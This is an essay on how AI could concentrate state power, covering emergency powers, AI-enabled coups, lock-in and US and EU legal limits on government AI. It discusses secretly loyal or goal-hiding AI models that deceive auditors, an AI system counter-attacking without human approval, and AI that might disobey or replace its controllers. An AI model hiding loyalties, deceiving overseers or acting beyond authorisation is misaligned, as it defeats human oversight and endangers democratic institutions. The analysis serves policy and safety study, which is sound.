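Most people use AI that a company runs on its own computers and can change at any time. Hall asks what would happen if someone told an AI agent to file a complaint against the company that runs it. A government could also press the company to alter what the agent says or to report what its user asks. Page's hopeful scenario therefore assumes that agents serve their individual users, and that competition and transparency limit the companies' influence over what the agents say.

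Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid much of this dependence, because nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on someone's computer. They need powerful hardware, but such hardware is becoming more common. According to Stanger, NVIDIA and Microsoft announced a chip in May 2026 that lets ordinary laptops run a model with 120 billion parameters.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best publicly available ones. This delay matters little to someone reading a budget or drafting an appeal, since last year's model can do both, but it matters more to a newspaper trying to find the holes in its own security before the government's hackers do. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some Chinese models refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics or answer them falsely. Switzerland has released a public alternative, Apertus, whose developers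 published its data and code as well as its weights. In 2025, Schneier and Sanders estimated that it was about a year behind the leading companies' models.

Even if citizens and governments had equal access to models, governments would have more computing power. A laptop may run one good agent, while a government with a data centre can run 100,000. One agent may be enough for a single lawsuit, but searching the records of a whole population takes far more. Stanger proposes a network of public AI systems run by libraries and other civic institutions, at a cost of $50–75 billion over five years. The annual cost would be about 2 per cent of the estimated $700 billion that the largest cloud companies will spend on infrastructure in 2026.

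Citizens can't use models that companies don't release to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and instead offered it to about 50 vetted partners. In June, President Trump signed an order letting companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models, which the National Security Agency selects through a classified process. That lead is short, but a government would have a much more lasting advantage if it could keep using a model the public never received.

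### Force and disorder

AI can give citizens better advice, but the government still controls the police and army. A prisoner may learn from AI that their arrest was illegal, and a court may agree, but an officer still has to release them. Similarly, an audit may prove that a minister stole money, but the police may still refuse to make an arrest. AI can help people record abuses, find one another and plan protests, which might persuade more soldiers to stand aside. This would help less if the government replaced soldiers with machines, because protesters couldn't persuade machines. Governments can also cut communications, as Bangladesh's did in July 2024. A model on a laptop would keep working during a shutdown, but its owner couldn't use it to reach anyone.

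Some AI capabilities could give citizens coercive power of their own. A model that finds flaws in software might let protesters disable surveillance cameras, but it would also let a gang shut down a hospital. In Taiwan, scammers' cheap deepfakes spread faster than the state could stop them, which is a milder form of the same problem. A society can also leave the narrow corridor because its state is too weak, and people who can't pay for private protection would then suffer most.

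That danger is the best argument for central control of AI. Stanger accepts part of it, agreeing that nobody should help an unverified stranger make a pathogen. She would require people to prove who they are before using the most dangerous capabilities and leave everything else open to all. But requiring dissidents to register could give the police a record of them. Stanger therefore wants systems whose operators can show which software they run but cannot see what people use it for. Apple already offers a version of this. Such systems would hide a user's questions, though not necessarily the fact that the person had registered.

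According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the trade-off between preventing AI misuse and avoiding a concentration of power in the government is an open problem. Some proposals would share access to the strongest systems among several institutions to guard against coups. The trade-off is worse for some capabilities than for others. Blocking AI help with pathogens barely weakens citizens against their rulers, since no legitimate opposition needs it. Blocking AI searches for software flaws weakens them more, because journalists and opposition parties have to defend their own systems. A government could exempt these groups, but it would then be deciding which journalists and parties qualify.

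## Emergency rule, coups and permanence

A government that restricts AI to keep people safe also gains some power over its opponents, and in an emergency it can claim much more. Obedient machines, close monitoring of officials and a flood of government messages would each help a ruler somewhat. Together they could help a ruler govern through emergency powers, seize power illegally, or weaken the checks on an elected government over several years.

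### Emergency powers

Rozenshtein explains that American presidents get emergency powers from both the Constitution and Congress. During the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln claimed constitutional authority to blockade Southern ports, enlarge the army and spend money that Congress had not approved. In March 1933, Franklin Roosevelt used a statute on trading with the enemy to close every bank in the country. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein spoke in October 2025. The number is less alarming than it sounds because most of them exist to support sanctions on foreigners, but presidents are clearly slow to give up emergency powers, and the oldest emergency, over Iran, dates from 1979.

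Rozenshtein argues that the main limit on these powers was that emergencies ended. AI could make emergencies continuous, because it lets hostile governments find weaknesses and attack infrastructure faster and on a larger scale. In his example, a foreign power uses AI to attack the electricity grid, banks or water plants. Within hours, the president invokes several laws, and AI monitors all network traffic and screens financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays, and the next emergency adds to it. The president's own AI systems might also assess the threats, in which case the office that gains power from an emergency would supply the evidence that one exists.

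Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies. The Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade, the internment of Japanese Americans and Donald Trump's first-term travel bans. It has sometimes ruled against presidents, but not always quickly. In 1952 it ended Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills after eight weeks. Prisoners at Guantánamo Bay waited more than six years before it ruled, in 2008, that they had a constitutional right to challenge their detention. The steel companies knew at once what the government had done to them and had good lawyers. People under AI surveillance would be in a weaker position than either group, because they can't sue over monitoring they don't know about.

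The law professor Ashley Deeks calls a related problem the "double black box". In Rozenshtein's account, the inner box is an AI system whose reasoning even its designers can't fully explain. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps Congress, the courts and the public from learning what the system did. A senator who gets past the secrecy still can't tell why the system acted, and an expert who might work that out has no access to the system.

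Speed makes this worse, because an AI system can act before the president or Congress knows what is happening. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign military AI probing the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. An American AI system decides in under a second that blocking the intruder is not enough, and within three minutes it has disrupted the other country's air defences and communications. The president is told at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN later that day.

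In this example the president has lost control too. The important decision came earlier, when somebody wrote the rules that let the system counter-attack without approval. Writing such rules takes weeks or months, so Congress would have time to examine them if it could see them. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to oversight than speed, and a legislature can do more about secrecy than about how a neural network reasons.

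### Seizing power

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, almost none of them in mature democracies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make those democracies vulnerable too. Hardly anyone attempts a coup in them now, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be as well. A country that replaced its soldiers with AI would lose this protection, regardless of its constitution.

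A plotter could stage a coup before machines had replaced the whole army. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because everyone else stayed out. Davidson told Filan in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so a minority can win if the majority believes the minority has already won. Designing military AI to do nothing during a constitutional crisis would therefore be risky, because if a tenth of the force served the plotters and the rest stood still, the plotters would win.

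Forethought describes three developments that would make such a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. There would be pressure to make government AI follow the law, but a president could reasonably argue that military systems should obey the commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurriedly deploys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. Davidson isn't sure that American law would forbid a robot army loyal to the president, since the framers of the Constitution never considered one. He does think it would plainly violate their intentions.

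A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. The head of an AI company might order the company's AI to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors and eventually to the systems that armies use. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover.

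Davidson saw several reasons why a company's attempt to seize power with secretly loyal AI might fail. Someone could test a stored copy of the model years later with better methods and expose the plan. An army would also use hundreds of different AI systems, which contractors and security staff would check, so a loyalty hidden in one general model might never reach the weapons. A president who publicly demands loyal machines doesn't have these problems. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own weapons, and suggested that this was because a manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons and rival manufacturers to cooperate. A dominant AI company might need neither, so the lack of past cases is less reassuring.

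Filan raised the further obstacle that a company able to build an AI with a hidden loyalty should worry that the AI has hidden goals of its own. Davidson replied that it is much easier to deliberately train a model to deceive outsiders than for a model to learn on its own to deceive its makers, so the company might still trust its own tests. But he accepted that plotters would have to deploy their AI in the army faster than a cautious company would. This would deter careful people, but they are probably not the people most likely to attempt a coup.

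The third development is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI for strategy, persuasion or hacking that nobody else can match. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI speeds up AI research, a head start of a few months could become an enormous lead. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, or a government may merge their projects for security. Inside a project, fewer employees would need access once AI did the research. Exclusive access also makes the other two developments easier, because a leader could use the AI to work out how to get loyal machines approved or how to hide an AI system's loyalty from auditors.

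In April 2025, Forethought wrote that all of this required AI far more capable than any that existed then. AI has improved very quickly since, and companies have begun to withhold their strongest models from the public, so exclusive access is now much closer. An army of loyal machines is still some way off, since no country has replaced its soldiers.

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson answered 10 per cent, without giving a time limit, and called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies or officials would control superhuman AI. He then supposed a chance of about 40 per cent that somebody would decide to do something egregious, and the same chance that it would work. Multiplying the two gives 16 per cent rather than 10, and Davidson added that the total should perhaps be higher because either a president or a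 company could try. The estimate is mainly evidence that someone who has studied the question closely considers a coup unlikely but far from negligible. Davidson thinks the risk is greater in China and Russia, where the ruler has already removed most of the obstacles.

### Erosion by an elected government

An elected leader can also remove the checks on his power one at a time, through courts, appointments and new laws, until nobody can stop him. Forethought calls the extreme case an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. The change is hard to date. Opponents fought back throughout, and in 2002 they removed President Hugo Chávez from office for two days.

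A government and its opponents spend years trying to outmanoeuvre each other, so a government with much better AI would have an advantage long before it had any robots. Forethought points out that AI could make selective prosecution easier, find loopholes in a constitution, or replace the staff of bodies meant to restrain the government. An electoral commission is an especially worrying case because it employs far fewer people than an army and its decisions can settle who governs.

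This route needs less advanced technology than the others. The features that Sania and colleagues linked to authoritarian practices, such as pooled data and weak checks on users, do not depend on the AI being accurate or sophisticated, so software a government bought several years ago could be enough.

Smith (2023), one of the political scientists behind selectorate theory, argues that a leader who mainly fears a mass uprising should widen the winning coalition, which moves the country towards democracy, while a leader who mainly fears a coup should shrink it. If Smith is right, automated forces would push rulers towards smaller coalitions, even rulers who never planned to become autocrats, because such forces reduce the danger of an uprising more than the danger of a coup. Since the choice depends on what the leader believes, overconfidence in the machines would have the same effect as good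 machines, at least until a large protest showed their limits.

Erosion need not start with a politician. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar argues that wealth, political power and control over information could each make the others easier to get. In her invented scenario, AI learns in 2029 to do AI research as well as human scientists, and the American government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. By 2035 the executives of two companies could take over openly but don't need to, because their systems already draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what its other members read.

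This scenario is weakest where it assumes that nearly everybody takes advice from the same two companies. If a senator could get a second opinion from an independent model, the bias would be much harder to hide. Hadshar accepts that competition might keep good models widely available and that AI could make government more transparent. Erosion also gives people more time to respond than a coup does, though they have to notice it while courts and elections still work.

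### How autocracies end

Most autocracies have not lasted very long. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules, often informal, about who can lead and whose interests count, so Iran's monarchy and the Islamic Republic that replaced it are two regimes. Their data cover 4,587 country-years, or about 16 years per regime. The true average is longer, because some regimes began before 1946 or were still in power in 2010. A few last much longer, such as communist rule in Russia, which survived for 74 years, and the Kim family's rule in North Korea, which began in 1948 and continues today.

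Removing a ruler often changes little. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and that more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. After Islamic extremists killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and ran the country in much the same way.

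How a ruler falls strongly affects what follows. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, reports that democracy followed 20 per cent of autocrats' departures between 1950 and 2012, including 45 per cent of departures through revolt but only 10 per cent of successful coups. Coups used to be the greater danger to autocrats. They removed almost half of those who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10 per cent in the decade to 2012. The share who fell amid revolt rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War.

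AI surveillance and automated forces are most useful against revolts, so they would obstruct the kind of exit most likely to lead to democracy. If 12 in every 100 departures come through revolt and 45 per cent of those lead to democracy, revolts produce about five of the roughly 20 new democracies per 100 departures. (This is approximate, because the figures cover different periods.) Stopping every revolt would therefore directly prevent about a quarter of transitions to democracy. The real loss would be greater, since some rulers negotiate or hold elections only because they fear a revolt.

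Rulers also fall through their own mistakes. Argentina's generals lost power after they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 and were defeated, and Augusto Pinochet of Chile lost a referendum in 1988 that he had expected to win. A good AI adviser might have helped them avoid these mistakes, if they had been willing to listen. Coups would remain possible as long as more than one person had some control over the machines.

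Surveillance at home does not stop a stronger foreign army, such as those that removed Adolf Hitler in 1945 and Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979, but AI might help deter one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a state could use AI to commit irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would harm the state itself. Invaders might believe this threat even if they would not believe one that a frightened dictator could still back out of.

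### Succession and lock-in

Even a ruler who avoids all these dangers will eventually die. The economist Bryan Caplan centred his argument about permanent dictatorship on this problem in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). A totalitarian system lasts only if each new leader wants to keep it. If each successor has a 90 per cent chance of wanting to keep it, the system has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten successions (0.9 to the power of ten). Raising each successor's chance to 99 per cent would raise the system's chance to about 90 per cent.

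On the website Econlib (2005), Caplan explained why such regimes find this hard. A state that shuts out the free world falls behind it in technology and military strength, but staying in contact exposes the state's future leaders to foreign ideas, and they may lose faith in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose through the Soviet party and then loosened its control, is a good example. Caplan therefore saw two great dangers: technology that helps to solve the problem of succession, and movement towards a world government, which would have no free rivals to make its future leaders lose faith.

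AI could weaken Caplan's dilemma even without a world government. If AI did a closed country's research, the country could keep up without sending its brightest young people abroad or letting them read foreign newspapers. The AI would probably have learned from foreign text, but its makers can censor what it tells people.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. He mentioned the "complexity and guesswork" involved when he quoted the estimate on Econlib (2008), and he did not derive it from data or a model. It also predates modern AI, so it is not an estimate of what AI will do.

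In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years or longer. They do not claim that this is likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls their paper the best extended discussion of the subject.

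People's values change as they age, and their heirs' values differ from theirs. Error correction can protect digital information from this kind of change. Suppose a stored bit (a single 0 or 1) has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping each year, and that errors in different copies are independent. With three copies and a yearly majority vote, the bit is corrupted only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which has about a three in a million chance of happening. With nine copies, at least five have to flip together, and the chance falls to about one in eight trillion. An institution could store an entire AI system in this way and restart the original whenever it wanted to check whether later versions still agreed with it.

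The institution would also have to withstand attacks by its enemies. Finnveden and his co-authors assume it starts with overwhelming economic and military power, so the absence of rival states matters a great deal to their argument, as it does to Caplan's.

However, preserving a ruler's instructions is easier than preserving his power. While he is alive, he will want to be able to change the instructions, because he may change his mind or find that the machines are not doing what he intended. If someone else can change them after he dies, that person becomes the new ruler, and the problem of succession returns. To prevent this, he would have to make the instructions unchangeable, which means giving up his own control and trusting that he has made no serious mistake. Some rulers might accept that near death, but a man who has spent his life gaining power seems unlikely to accept it earlier.

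### Does superintelligence end democracy by default?

A stronger claim is that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if a democracy built it first and it did exactly what its controllers asked. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. On this argument, its controllers could defeat the army and ignore the courts, so elections would continue only while they allowed it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take the danger seriously but do not go this far. Forethought believes the right precautions could reduce the risk of harm from AI-enabled coups to a very low level.

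The argument is sound if one small group is far ahead of everyone else and the AI obeys only that group, but superintelligence could exist without either being true.

How far ahead a group gets depends on how fast AI improves. If the leader's capability doubles every d months and a rival is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If capability doubles once a year, a leader six months ahead of its rival is about 1.4 times as capable, which is hardly enough to let it ignore everyone else. If capability doubles every month, the same six months make it 64 times as capable. So the current closeness of the leading companies is reassuring only if progress does not accelerate much. Hadshar mentions that the lead might stay small if AI that improves itself soon runs into limits, letting others catch up, or if capability comes to depend less on very expensive training, allowing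 more companies to compete.

Foreign rivals could also intervene before a lead in AI became decisive. The essay *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?* describes a proposed form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to gain AI supremacy can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The threat of sabotage might deter a government from trying to dominate the world, but it would do less to prevent a domestic coup, which rivals might not notice or might welcome. Living under that threat would also give governments a reason for more secrecy and emergency powers.

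Most rulers would depend on foreign suppliers for chips and models, and those suppliers could refuse to sell or attach conditions. Davidson worries that this would only delay them, because China could eventually sell powerful AI to any autocracy that wanted it. The constraint is weakest in the United States and China, where a seizure of power would do the most damage. Davidson expects American companies to compete to sell AI abroad at low prices as long as power in the United States remains divided. An American dictator could order them all to charge extortionate prices or stop selling, and other countries might have nowhere else to buy.

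Quarrels among the powerful may be a better protection against dictatorship than foreign pressure. Until automation is complete, a would-be dictator needs the help of generals, engineers and party leaders, whom he can replace with AI once he has won. Forethought treats this as one of the worst features of an AI-enabled coup, but it also gives those people a strong reason to refuse. Plotters ordinarily expect a share of power afterwards, but a ruler with a loyal AI workforce would no longer need them, and they could put little trust in any promise he made. Still, each of them may hope to end up in control, or may not understand what AI can do until it is too late to object.

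The AI might not obey its controllers either. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI is becoming a source of power that the law cannot classify as legal or illegal, because the law punishes persons, and an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be deterred by punishment. He thinks authoritarian states would be as exposed to this power as democracies, just as they are to pollution from across the border. Veitch underestimates what states can do, since a government can prosecute the people who run a system or cut off its electricity. But he is right that more AI does not necessarily give a ruler more control.

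This is a good objection to the idea of a permanent human dictator, but it gives little reason to think democracy is safe. Davidson points out that a president who wrongly believed his robot army was loyal could still stage a successful coup with it, and the AI might then replace him. Doubts about the AI's loyalty protect a democracy only if they stop him from relying on it in the first place.

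## Constitutional and statutory limits

A president can depend on AI, loyal or not, only after the government has bought and deployed it. Constitutions and statutes can restrict both the purchase and the deployment while courts and legislatures still have people to enforce their decisions. But much existing law assumes that the government has too few staff to watch everyone or enforce every rule, so it restrains an AI-enabled government less than its drafters probably expected.

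### Searches and purchased data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a judge's warrant to search a home or listen to a call. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for information they share with a company, such as the numbers they dial. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone without a warrant, and the Court ruled 5–4 that they had needed one. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that phones record people's movements automatically and that people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone.

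Agencies argue that *Carpenter* covers data they force a company to hand over, not data they buy. The FBI's director confirmed in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data. As of April 2026, no court had decided whether *Carpenter* applies to such purchases, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026). The agencies' argument fits the ruling's narrow wording better than its reasoning, since people have no more choice about what their phones record when an agency buys the records than when it demands them.

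*Carpenter* also concerns only how the government gets records. Once an agency lawfully holds data, the Fourth Amendment puts few limits on the software it can run on them. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing between agencies but exempts "routine uses", which the agencies largely define themselves.

### Presidential power and discretion

The main precedent on what a president may do without Congress is the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Courts mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden it. Congress has been silent about most government uses of AI, so a president who ran every agency's memos through an AI model of his own preferences would be acting with uncertain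 authority. Congress could reduce that authority to its weakest by forbidding the practice in an ordinary statute.

The US Supreme Court still enforces such limits in emergencies, at least in economic cases. In February 2026 it held that a 1977 emergency statute did not let Donald Trump impose tariffs, about a year after he began using the statute to do so.

American law restrains enforcement much less. Courts presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule (*Heckler v. Chaney*, 1985), and no doctrine gives speeding drivers a right to go unpunished because there are too few police to catch them. People whom officials single out have a stronger claim, but it is hard to prove. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Court held that people who say police arrested them for their speech generally lose if the police had good reason to suspect a crime. They can still sue if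 they have objective evidence that police don't usually arrest others for the same conduct.

That evidence has been hard to find, but a system that recorded every violation would contain it, because its records would include everyone the police had let off. If defendants could see those records, automated selective enforcement might be easier to challenge than selective enforcement by people, which gives a ruler a reason to keep the records secret.

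Courts defer most to the government on national security. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the challengers could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was about to. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, which sometimes ends a case. A classified AI system, which Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", may therefore never come before a judge in an ordinary lawsuit.

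### The EU's AI Act and a German ruling

The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. Governments may not score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated matters. Police may not use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based only on a profile or personality assessment. The Act also bans indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage to build facial recognition databases, and using biometric data to infer people's political opinions.

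Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A force that used live recognition to detain past protesters before a holiday, as Moscow's police reportedly did, would break these rules. Searching recorded footage is a "high-risk" use, which is legal under certain conditions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

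But the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a contractor operates it. A system loses the exemption if police also use it for ordinary crime. The government is the first to decide what counts as national security, so a ruler could try to exempt much of the surveillance of protesters by calling them a security threat. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply. Penalties are also weaker for states than for companies. A company that breaks the bans faces fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities.

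Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt more directly with analysis in February 2023, when it ruled on laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg run software across their databases to find connections between people. Hesse's system used software from Palantir. The court held that automated analysis of data police had already collected could produce new knowledge about a person, and that this was a separate intrusion needing its own justification. The more data police combine and the more powerful their method, the stronger their reason must be. For the most intrusive analysis, they need specific facts that point to a danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty.

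The court struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace its own. Hesse rewrote the law that summer and kept the software, so the ruling changed only the conditions for using it. Still, the German principle suits AI better than *Carpenter* does, because it covers what a government can learn from records it already has.

### Warrants for purchased data

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in March 2026, would close part of the gap in American law. As the Foundation for American Innovation explains, federal agencies would need a warrant to buy Americans' data from brokers. Law enforcement would need one to obtain location data by any method, and to compel companies to disclose browsing histories, searches or conversations with AI chatbots. Agencies would also need a warrant to read Americans' messages collected under Section 702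 while targeting foreigners. The bill makes exceptions for life-threatening emergencies and for people who consent.

Judges would enforce the bill by refusing warrants, and criminal defendants could challenge evidence that police obtained without one. These safeguards protect people much less when the government doesn't intend to prosecute. If an agency uses location data only to decide whom to intimidate or dismiss, there may be no trial at which anyone could object.

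Companies could also still voluntarily give non-location data to the government without a warrant. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests requiring users' informed consent for this, but a company that depends on government contracts would have a strong reason to get that consent and share the data. The bill would do little about tax, benefit and border records, which the government doesn't need to buy.

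Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Its supporters may do better in the new Congress, where a coalition of campaign groups expected members who favour a warrant rule to have more leverage (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). The coalition urged the current Congress not to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two leading Democrats on intelligence, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to renew it before the new Congress began.

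### Expiry dates

Section 702 also shows the limits of expiry dates. Congress had given it one, could not agree on new terms, and let it lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court approves the programme's scope for a year at a time, and that the law allows collection until the latest approval, from March, runs out. The expiry date has still given opponents some leverage, because the government has had to ask Congress for a renewal. But the government is under much less pressure to compromise when collection can continue past the deadline.

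Presidential emergencies have a weaker limit. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which requires little more than a notice. The act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress can't use such votes to override the executive, so Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to end an emergency. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

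Several bills since then would reverse the default, ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. Congress could end an emergency by doing nothing, which a president could not veto. Courts could enforce the limit fairly easily because judges would only need to check a date, not decide whether the emergency was real.

But a loyal majority could keep voting for renewal. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times, then put several of its powers into ordinary law. A government could also do a lot with AI in thirty days. In Alan Rozenshtein's example of a 48-hour cyberattack, the government could install its monitoring, collect what it wanted and let the emergency expire on schedule. To prevent this, the law would also have to make agencies switch off systems installed under emergency powers and delete the data,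 with an outside auditor to check.

### Approval before deployment

A legislature could require its own approval before the government deploys especially powerful AI. Germany's parliament already has to approve armed missions abroad, so armed forces can work under such a rule. Agencies would have to explain a system before deploying it, and courts or auditors could block spending on anything the legislature had not approved.

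However, a powerful AI system is much harder to define than a mission abroad. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and that systems still in research or testing don't count. A plot to seize power might need only a powerful model and a dozen users. A better threshold would depend on what a system can do and what it controls, although officials would then argue about whether each update made it a new system.

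*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would exempt some weapons from its review requirements if the Pentagon notified Congress and Congress did not object. Under *Chadha*, a congressional objection may have no legal force unless it is enacted as law. Congress would have a stronger legal position if it banned a category of system and then passed a statute for each exception. This would be slow, and members who felt rushed might approve broad exceptions to save time.

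### Human control over lethal force

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can assess the situation and launch a weapon that then operates by itself, without anyone approving each shot. The directive does not cover cyber operations or unarmed machines such as surveillance drones. Senior officials can waive its reviews when there is an urgent military need.

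The executive can also easily change a directive. On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite it. Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could put American troops and allies at risk.

Later that month the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would put much stronger rules into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Commanders would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The bill would ban AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, and some kinds of domestic surveillance. An earlier bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would have let the defence secretary waive the ban on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances, but Just Security notes that the committee left the waiver out.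 Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's text is less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills.

The House's bill would mostly require the Pentagon to revise its own policy. Negotiators could keep, weaken or drop anything in either version. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, although Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still differed.

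| Measure | Main provisions on military AI | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act, fiscal 2026 | Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the weapons directive, and must assess major AI systems | Law since December 2025 |
| Senate committee bill, fiscal 2027 | Three bans, human responsibility for force, testing, records of failures | Committee approved it in June 2026 |
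| House bill, fiscal 2027 | Pentagon must update its policy within a year and set up incident reporting | House passed it in July 2026 |
| Negotiated bill, fiscal 2027 | Compromise drawn from the two bills above | Text released, not yet law |

Current law therefore requires the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons but mostly leaves their use to the executive. Even the Senate committee's rules would offer limited protection against a coup. They would keep a human commander responsible for each weapon, but a single willing commander could meet that requirement, whereas thousands of soldiers might once have refused to take part. Congress could require approval from someone outside the president's chain of command, such as a state governor, before armed machines operate inside the country. A president would probably challenge that requirement in court as interference with the commander-in-chief's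 powers.

### When review becomes a formality

Human control means little if the person in control approves everything. According to Just Security, American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign in Iran, ten times as many as they could process before they had the AI system Maven. One officer reviewing them all without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, or about 63 officers each working one eight-hour shift. Just Security points out that the Senate bills don't specify how much time and information a reviewer needs. A critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft calls the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole that could make such a law meaningless.

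Reviewers also tend to trust a system that is usually right. The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring two people to confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it. Two people may still make the same mistake when they are tired, and governments can drop the requirement for policing if they consider it disproportionate.

A better approach would be to measure how many errors the review catches. Airport security services test their staff by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray scans of real bags. An inspector could add 100 false targets, or 100 innocent people, to the cases that officers review. If the officers approved 80 of them, the review would be catching only a fifth of such errors, and the law could require the agency to slow down until the figure improved. This test would not require anyone to define "meaningful" control first. But it would work only for errors that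 the inspector could recognise, and only if the agency could not tell the reviewers which cases were false.

### Inspectors, damages and the right to refuse

An inspector general for AI could run such tests. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside American agencies who can demand documents and publish reports but generally can't order an agency to stop. An AI inspector general would need access to instructions, logs and model versions, and staff able to understand them. The president might also dismiss the inspector general, even unlawfully. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could have dismissed them again with proper notice. An auditor who worked for Congress would be harder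 to remove. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president alone.

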